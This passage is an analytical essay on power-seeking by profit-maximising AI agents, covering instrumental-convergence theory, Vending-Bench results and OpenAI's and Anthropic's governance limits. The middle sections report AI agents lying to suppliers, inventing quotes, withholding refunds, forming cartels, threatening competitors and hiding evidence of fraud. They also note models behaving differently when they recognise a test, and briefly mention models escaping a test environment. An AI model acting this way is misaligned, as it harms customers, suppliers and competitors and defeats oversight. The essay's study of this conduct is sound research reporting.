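For a profit-maximiser, the source of the problem is the designers, who chose the goal because it makes money rather than drawing it at random from a space of possible goals. Competition gives other designers a reason to choose the same goal.

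Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time that he values more than the money and he would probably fail. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on the risks, the alternatives and what the agent would have to give up, as well as on the benefits.

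He then tests the thesis with an agent whose desires are random. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. For example, an agent that wants to calculate pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize more resources. With more than two options, or with choices that unfold over time, Gallow finds only three biases. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources. The biases may also be small, since Gallow counts anything above an even share as a bias. With ten options, that means any probability over 10%.

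The bias towards keeping choices open for later fits the customer example, where waiting keeps three contracts available. Gallow denies that this bias is a desire for power in any ordinary sense. An agent whose only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by hoarding resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

Gallow gets even odds by assuming that the agent's random desires are independent, so an observer who learns how much the agent likes one outcome learns nothing about how much it likes the others. A profit-maximiser's desires don't fit this assumption, because anyone who knows how much profit two outcomes bring knows which one it prefers. For the same reason, the 3/4 in the customer example doesn't apply to a profit-maximiser. If contract A pays $5 million a year and the others pay $3 million, the firm should sign contract A.

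His point about billionaires also applies to a profit-maximiser, with one change. A person may value free time more than a fortune, but a profit-maximiser values time only for the money it could make elsewhere. If it has just $100 million to spend, and a new warehouse would bring a better return than the lobbying campaign, it should build the warehouse. A company rich enough to do both has no reason to choose between them.

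### Optimal policies and trained models

Even a sound theorem about optimal policies might have little bearing on the AI systems that people train. Turner and colleagues point out that in most real tasks the agent lacks some information, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. There is a policy under which a given person picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that this person has the power to win the lottery. Similarly, there may be a sequence of donations that would give a company control of a legislature, but the company can't use it if nobody can work out what it is.

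Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reply that the tendency doesn't depend on optimality. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as the reward, readily redirects it towards other outcomes. Many imperfect procedures have this property, including some that learn by trial and error. If most outcomes can be reached only by taking the action that keeps options open, then most settings will lead such a procedure to take it. They also strengthen an earlier result by showing that, in a small example environment, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the shufflings of any reward function, where the 2019 proof gave at least half.

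Turner has since become much more critical of the original work. His plain-language explanation of it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, now opens with a May 2023 note calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that it gives an unrealistic picture of reward. In the theorems, the agent pursues reward, but a trained model may come to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A model trained on profit might likewise become fixated on closing sales, even ones that lose money.

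This objection is strong against the claim that training on profit produces a profit-maximiser, but weaker against the claim that profit-seeking behaviour will spread, because markets select systems by their results, whatever their goals. Owners will keep the agents that make money and replace the ones that hoard keys.

However, selection probably does little to encourage the pursuit of political influence. In the lobbying example, the spending changes the outcome one time in fifty, and years may pass before anyone knows the result. A payoff that rare and delayed has little effect on which behaviours training or a market favours. The gains from a misleading discount or from squeezing a supplier show up in the accounts within days, so training on money earned is more likely to reinforce unscrupulous business practices of that kind.

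An agent that is simply told to maximise profit doesn't need the signal. If it can estimate the odds and plan over several years, it can work out that the campaign is worth $200 million without having seen one succeed. On this reasoning, the systems most likely to buy political influence are capable planners with a broad instruction to make money, whatever their training rewarded.

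## What AI agents do when told to maximise profit

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, gives AI agents a simulated vending machine to run and tells them to make as much money as they can. The agents choose how to treat suppliers, customers and competitors, so the tests are close to an experiment on how a capable planner pursues profit when it has no other goal. However, the agents cannot lobby a government or fund a candidate in these tests.

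In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, mainly tested whether models could stay coherent over a long task. He also tested whether they could acquire capital, which an AI system would need in many hypothetical disaster scenarios. He did not set out to study misconduct. The models of that time were poor at both tasks. The best made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

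Later models ran the business well, and some also began to cheat without being told to. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson compares the incentive to cheat with the incentive to commit tax fraud, since someone who gets away with it keeps more money.

### One year, one score

In the current version, each agent starts with $500 and runs a machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. The site costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt. Some suppliers are dishonest, honest ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds.

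Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores an agent by how much money it has in the bank at the end. The published part of the agent's instructions tells it to maximise profits and warns that only its final balance will count.

A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored separately. In the July 2026 games, the agents knew that their competitors were AI models but not which ones, because they all wrote under human names. They could also send complaints to a management address. Every complaint received the same noncommittal reply, and management never stepped in, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch article.

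The misconduct that followed consisted of dishonesty, collusion and attempts to control others. An agent that invents a rival quote to get a discount is being dishonest, but the supplier can still refuse. Agents that agree on a minimum price are colluding, but each has consented. Control means deciding what a competitor charges even when the competitor objects. Only control is power-seeking in the sense used so far. Accumulating money doesn't count, because making money is the agent's task.

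### Cartels, threats and broken truces

Andon Labs says the trouble began with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Futurism reported that Opus averaged just over $8,000 over the solo year, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500. Some of that came from lying to suppliers. Opus told one supplier that it bought from them exclusively, ordering more than 500 units a month. When the supplier offered a discount, Opus replied that other distributors were quoting much less. According to Inc., it had made those quotes up. Claude World adds that Opus was in fact buying from competitors, and that its claim of loyalty got it a 40% price cut. Opus also promised customers refunds that it never sent, and its end-of-year review listed refund avoidance among its successes.

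In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into a cartel that raised the price of water to $3. It also steered them towards expensive suppliers and charged them high prices for stock when they had run out. The cartel was collusion and the supplier advice was dishonest, but the high prices were ordinary hard bargaining.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, went further. *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's own assessment, describes how the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. This is the clearest attempt at control in any of the tests. The model's position resembles that of the delivery firm once every other carrier has closed, except that the competitor could presumably have looked for another supplier, so the threat had force only while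 switching was slow or expensive.

Opus 4.8, released in May, was milder. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less price-fixing than in earlier models and none of their other deceptive or power-seeking conduct. In one game, the model's reasoning (the text it writes before acting) mentioned that someone might report it for collusion. The model found no rule against coordinating prices, went ahead, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against competitors that abandoned the agreed price, and warned one that it would "bleed out first". Andon Labs treats these threats as part of price-fixing, but they are also attempts to control what an unwilling competitor charges, so the finding of no power-seeking looks slightly generous.

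More of the old behaviour came back with Claude Fable 5 in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared it with Opus 4.8 in a separate set of business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 had more chances to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but even allowing for that, it proposed coordination more than twice as often. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

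Fable 5 also planned to become a competitor's wholesaler, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Its aim, like Mythos Preview's, was control, although this plan is weaker evidence than an actual threat.

The July games matched Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Early in one game, when all three were paying $1.50 for a drink, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to management and asked for a penalty.

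Such deals broke down because an agent could make more money by undercutting the others. Andon Labs notes that Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. If three machines all charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each makes a profit of 65 cents per item on a third of the sales. An agent that drops its price by one cent makes 64 cents per item on nearly all the sales, so it almost triples its profit until the others respond.

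Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one, according to *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026). Opus 5 once rejected a price floor, saying it would violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, even though it had just proposed dividing the products among the machines, which is also collusion. It later offered Sol a price agreement while planning in its reasoning to undercut Sol on the most profitable items. After making a separate deal with Kimi, it cut its prices and didn't admit it for a week.

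Opus 5 also began selling wholesale to the other machines and planned to open more of its own. Nobody had assigned it either job, though both are ordinary ways for a business to grow. But it tried to control its competitors' retail prices by offering large discounts on stock only to those that followed its pricing demands. This didn't get far, at least with Sol, which refused and reported Opus to management. A discount that competitors can turn down is still trade, and Opus would have gained real control only if they had nowhere else to buy.

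### The models of autumn

By late September the pattern had changed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs for each model and four Arena games between them, and found no collusion by any of the three, including Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's AI company. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

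All three did deceive suppliers. Opus 5.5 took the prices it had really paid, lowered them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those amounts for months. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had just refused. The competing supplier matched the $1.00 price.

GPT-6 Sol kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to competitors and suppliers, refused most refunds, and wrote a standing policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments.

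OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest average of any model, $15,515, and Andon Labs says that it never lied. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. This test probably misses some deceptions, but Andon Labs applied it to the other models too and found that several of them lied many times.

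### Whether misconduct paid

If cheating were the main way to make money in these tests, the worst-behaved models should be the richest. They aren't.

| Model | Average solo balance | Dishonesty | Collusion | Attempts at control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found | None reported | None reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept unbilled goods | None | None reported |
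| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, ignored refund requests | In all six Arena games | Discounts tied to competitors' prices |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and competitors, hid shipments | None | None reported |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, refused refunds | Considered and rejected | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Invented quotes, false refund promises | Organised a cartel | Supply leverage |
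| Claude Fable 5 | Outside the top ten | Invented a quote | Started cartels | Plan to make a competitor dependent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Outside the top ten | None found | Joined cartels | Threats of a price war |

General competence seems to matter much more to profit than willingness to cheat. The most honest model earned the most, but Opus 4.8, which was also fairly honest, did badly. The failures Andon Labs describes had little to do with scruples. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, left its machine mostly empty, and charged far more than its competitors for a Coke. Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8 and still finished behind it in the Arena.

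Individual lies were profitable, as the 40% discount and the matched soda price show. Refusing refunds was less profitable than one might think. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 across six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If both figures cover the same six games, these payments cost Sol about $109 a game. According to TechFeed, Sol's average final balance was roughly $7,400, against $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. Sol also behaved badly, proposing a price floor and then undercutting it, but it won without the 11 broken truces.

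These comparisons are between different models, so they can't show how much Opus 5 would have made without misconduct. Measuring that would require running the same model in two versions of the test, one with the misconduct blocked. The simulation also leaves out most of the penalties for cheating. Management never acts, there are no courts, and the year ends before a bad reputation can do much damage. Astra came first even under these conditions, which is fairly strong evidence that a capable agent doesn't need to lie to make money.

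An owner who looked only at returns would have almost no reason to prefer the honest model. One year of the test costs $810 in computing charges with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After those charges, the honest model is ahead by less than $400, which is smaller than the ordinary variation between its own runs.

### Penalties, prompts and pretence

Some agents appear to have weighed the gains from cheating against likely penalties, as a profit-maximiser would before buying influence. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because it could see no clear penalty. When Opus 4.8 turned down collusion, its reasoning usually mentioned rules and possible punishment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had turned it down because "ethics and integrity matter more".

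Fable 5 would lie and collude but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model avoids actions that an overseer would easily detect, regardless of how harmful they are. If so, its behaviour would depend heavily on how closely someone was watching. The company warns against reading too much into one evaluation. A simpler explanation is that training data and safety training include clearer condemnation of fraud than of colluding on prices in a friendly email.

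The wording of the instructions also affects how agents behave. In at least some Arena games, the prompt included a warning that only the most profitable agents would continue operating and that the rest "will be shut down". Because of this threat, the agents' conduct wasn't purely a response to the profit goal. Instructions can also restrain agents. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. A business that wants an honest agent should therefore at least include honesty in its instructions.

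A more awkward problem is that the agents often recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway", and Opus 4.6 had referred to "in-game time". An agent that treats the simulation as a game may cheat more than it would with real people. Petersson doesn't find this comforting. He told TechCrunch that people can do terrible things in video games without alarming anyone because others trust them to know what is real, and that it is less obvious that AI models can tell.

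An agent that recognises a test can also become timid. Claude Fable 5.2, tested in November, remembered details of how the benchmark sets prices from the paper about it. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese report on the test, the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. Its suspicions were partly right, since Andon Labs had programmed suppliers to fail. Anthropic cautions about its own simulated audits that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, and may recognise one without showing it in writing.

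The samples are also small. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, notes that each is an average of five runs. Opus 5's average beat Opus 4.7's by only $245, and the margin of error on its own score was about $2,100, so its "record" in July could easily have been luck. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is a little stronger. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least as wide as 9 to 4 would still appear about one time in ten. The emails and the reasoning are stronger evidence that models differ than the counts are.

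Broader measures of honesty are also not enough to predict how a model will act in business. In July, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. A few days later, Andon Labs published its account of the cartels. Both findings can be true if the pressure to make a profit brings out conduct that other tests rarely provoke.

### Fraud for the company, and businesses with real money

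Agents may also protect a company's profits by hiding other people's wrongdoing. In *I Must Delete the Evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) put AI agents in a simulated company where evidence of fraud and violent harm threatened the business. Many of the models suppressed the evidence to protect the company's profit, while some behaved properly.

This is dishonesty on an owner's behalf and gives the agent no power of its own. It still matters to the wider argument, because an agent that deletes the evidence may be doing the job of an accountant or secretary who would have gone to the police.

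*Make Me a Million-Bench*, which Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026, tested AI agents with real money instead of in a simulation. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses. They had $1,000 for every business, a bank account, a debit card and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

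In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 businesses run by AI agents lost money, a total of $2,742 before computing costs. Losses ranged from $18 for an exhibition business to $503 for a same-day printer of funeral programmes. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with the smallest average loss, $89 per business. It sold nothing, spent little on advertising and applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business.

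The misconduct was minor compared with that in the Arena. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have, while Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. None of this was collusion or an attempt at control, but the agents had little opportunity for either, because they had only three days to trade, held no stock that competitors needed and were under rules that forbade some of the obvious abuses. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the agents' ability than of whether they would seek control. An agent that cannot yet make a profit from a website selling Christmas greetings is some way from economic dominance, although Andon Labs thinks the models are getting close to running a profitable business alone.

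### When profit is the training signal

The agents described so far were instructed to make money, but the Vending-Bench results also hint at how training for business affects a model. Andon Labs attributes Opus 4.8's poor performance to Anthropic's decision to drop some training in "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents", which it says had also contributed to dishonest dealing. Without that training, the model was more honest and easier to swindle. Opus 5 was good at business and dishonest again. This is suggestive, but any two models differ in several other ways, and nobody outside Anthropic can vary the training one part at a time.

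In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University had small AI models write competing sales pitches for the same product. Simulated customers, played by another AI model, read the pitches and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the pitch-writing models on the customers' choices and compared the trained models with the original versions. They did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and social media posts for simulated readers.

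Training made the models more persuasive and less truthful, even though they had instructions to stay truthful and keep to the facts supplied. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In the elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

The percentages for deception are relative increases, so a large increase can start from a low base. The simulated customers never received the product. Real customers can return it, complain or shop elsewhere, which would teach a seller that some exaggerations lose money. Voters have fewer remedies, because years may pass before they can tell whether a campaign claim was true, and by then the winner has held office. Only the election experiment scored the models on winning political power. They learned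 to win by misleading people, which is dishonesty rather than taking control, but a candidate who won this way would hold the office.

Collusion can also emerge from training, even when the software is much simpler than a language model and the algorithms don't communicate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each algorithm estimated how much long-term profit every possible price would bring, given the prices all sellers had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated its estimates based on what it earned.

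These algorithms were not programmed to cooperate and could not send messages, but they learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price. The other cut its price too, which wiped out the gain from undercutting, and then both gradually returned to the old level. The algorithms had learned to punish price cuts. The Arena cartels had no such punishment, and an agent that undercut the others could take most of the sales before anyone reacted.

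The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and critics often object that few firms could experiment for that long. Language models remove much of that delay. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in wording affected the result, and agents whose prompt stressed long-term profit charged more than agents whose prompt also pointed out that a lower price usually sells more units. A shop owner could write either prompt in good faith without realising that one of them would raise prices at nearby shops too.

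Some evidence comes from real markets, although it concerns conventional pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. The stations didn't announce when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred the dates from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Profit margins rose at stations with local competitors. Where only two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, as one would expect if it had softened competition and not merely become better at predicting demand.

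Competition law is poorly prepared for price coordination by AI. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices, but matching a competitor's high price is not illegal by itself. The agents in the Arena made their offers in emails that an investigator could have read, whereas two pricing programs that have each learned to retaliate when the other cuts its price leave no such messages.

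## OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's trust: limits on profit inside companies

A company worried about the effects of pursuing profit can try to restrain itself before the law does, by limiting what investors earn or by giving control to people who don't share in the profits. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did both in 2019. It dropped the limit on earnings in 2025, but a nonprofit still controls the company. Anthropic has never had such a limit, but a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of its directors.

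Promises like these cost little while a company is small. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly" (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). By then, hundreds of billions of dollars may be at stake, and the people who set the limit can often change it.

### OpenAI's charter and the hundredfold cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no owners to pay. In early filings that Fortune (2026) reviewed, it described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

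In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. But OpenAI set no test for when a concentration of power is undue, and it gave nobody the job of enforcing the promise.

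OpenAI (2019) explained that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure let it raise that much while putting its mission first. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company controlled by its nonprofit. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, and OpenAI expected to agree on lower ones with later investors.

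TechCrunch calculated at the time that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $400 million, they would keep all of it. If it came to $5 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion. The cap would make no difference if the company was an ordinary success, or even a spectacular one. OpenAI designed it for the case in which AI made the company enormously rich.

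In that case, the cap would also have changed who gained from political influence. In the earlier lobbying example, investors who had reached their cap would get none of the expected gain, so they would have no financial reason to want the campaign. The nonprofit would get all of it, and its directors might still approve the spending because they believed the money would do good. OpenAI tried to keep those directors impartial by letting only a minority of them own a stake in the company and barring those who did from votes where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

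### How the cap came off

The nonprofit's control of OpenAI failed under pressure before the profit cap did. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. They had the legal power to remove him, but using it risked losing the company's staff.

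The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let OpenAI's profit cap rise over time. By October 2025 the company was worth about $500 billion. Ignoring dilution from new shares, any stake bought when OpenAI was worth less than $5 billion had grown more than a hundredfold on paper. The cap was therefore close to costing the earliest investors real money.

New investors also wanted the profit cap removed. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, reportedly approved $22.5 billion for OpenAI on the condition that the company complete its restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

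Besides removing the cap, OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She and her counterpart in California pressed the company to change the plan, and it did. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

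According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them own ordinary shares with no cap on what they can earn. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

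The nonprofit is better off with shares than with the profit cap if OpenAI does fairly well, but probably worse off if OpenAI does extraordinarily well. Under the old rules, it might have waited decades for any profits above the cap, while now it has shares it can sell. Suppose OpenAI became worth $50 trillion, a hundred times its 2025 value, and the ownership percentages stayed the same. The Foundation would have $13 trillion in shares, plus whatever the warrant added, and the other owners would hold most of the remaining $37 trillion. Under the old rules, everything above those owners' caps would have gone to the nonprofit.

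The coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed OpenAI's restructuring, welcomes the Foundation's stake because the Foundation can start spending sooner. That stake was worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026. But the coalition objects to removing the profit cap, which had limited investors' influence in futures where OpenAI becomes exceptionally powerful. Economic dominance could also turn into political control in those futures, so OpenAI gave up the limit that mattered most for preventing this.

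### What the attorneys general kept

The two states agreed not to object in return for conditions on how OpenAI makes decisions. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has appeared since. In May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delays lasted or what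 they cost.

As of September, every director of the OpenAI nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the company it oversees. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to oversight. Two directors who joined both boards in July run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

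That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The safety committee is made up of part-time directors who can stop only what they are told about, and it isn't publicly known whether they had heard about the earlier failures that led to the break-in.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

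The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 tried to restrain the company through rules about who controls it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

This duty permits directors to forgo profit more than it requires them to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference to ABC News. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, but his offer was so far above the company's value that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations, though they would still have been free to sell.

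Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to ensure that the company's directors take its public purpose seriously. The trust owns a single special share that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In October 2026 four of the trust's five seats were filled, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly by choosing the directors who supervise its managers.

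In its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic introduced a second centre of control. Another special share, held through a company owned by seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic's leaders had never held extra votes before, and these were meant to help shield them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

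The seven founders vote the share as a group, and any four who agree can decide how it votes. If no four agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026). Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at that price, and the seven founders together owned roughly 9% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. After that, they will own about 2% of Anthropic but still cast 50.1% of the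 votes.

The pledges would therefore considerably reduce the founders' wealth but not their control over the company. A founder who gives away most of a fortune has less personal reason to chase profit, but also less to lose from a bad decision. Anthropic has separately put about 5% of its stock, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a fund for public benefit. The fund grows with the company's profits but doesn't limit them.

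### Who can change the limits

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and stood to receive profits above the cap, so it had both the power and a reason to defend the cap, but its board unanimously approved the restructuring. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might update the structure "as the world changes", so investors and the public knew the cap might not last.

The nonprofit's remaining control is harder to remove without anyone noticing. It rests on a special class of shares that only the nonprofit's board can give up. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit must give the state 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of those shares. This gives the state time to investigate and go to court, though not an explicit veto. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.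 OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public by 2027, and Not For Private Gain wants it to confirm that the nonprofit's powers will survive the sale.

The trust's power over Anthropic depends heavily on an agreement that the public can't read. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops reviewed the company's charter shortly before the offering. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required consent from the trust and from large majorities of several classes of shareholder. Loops found no way in the charter for shareholders to override the trust, but presumed that the unpublished agreement lets a large majority of them dissolve the trust.

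The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the later registration statement that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If so, the trust can restrain the company only while one of those groups supports it, and both own a great deal of Anthropic stock. The founders' share expires once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their voting company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

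### A promise to share a windfall

A company could also promise part of its profits to the public without changing who controls it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate a substantial share of any extremely large profits, with "extremely large" defined relative to world economic output. The best time to sign is early, while a windfall looks unlikely, because the promise then costs a company little in expectation and may win it goodwill.

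Suppose a company promised to give away a fifth of any annual profit above 1% of world GDP, or about $1.1 trillion. It would owe nothing if it made $100 billion, and $200 billion if it made $2.1 trillion. The company would keep most of its profit, so the promise would spread wealth but do little to stop the company from using the rest to buy influence.

No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause. OpenAI's cap was the nearest equivalent, and its removal suggests that companies have more reason to renegotiate such promises as a windfall becomes more likely, because keeping them becomes more expensive. A legally binding promise helps only if somebody is willing to enforce it. The beneficiary of OpenAI's cap was a nonprofit. Most of its directors also oversaw the business, and they agreed to give up the cap. An outside beneficiary, such as a government or an independent charity,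 would probably have demanded more in return.

### Whether investors wear the limits away

OpenAI's history fits the view that companies abandon self-imposed limits once they need enough capital. OpenAI kept its profit cap while it needed a few billion dollars, and removed it when a single investor could make $22.5 billion depend on restructuring.

Anthropic's history fits it much less well. The company told buyers of its shares that they generally would not be able to affect any shareholder vote, yet it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors increasingly accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years.

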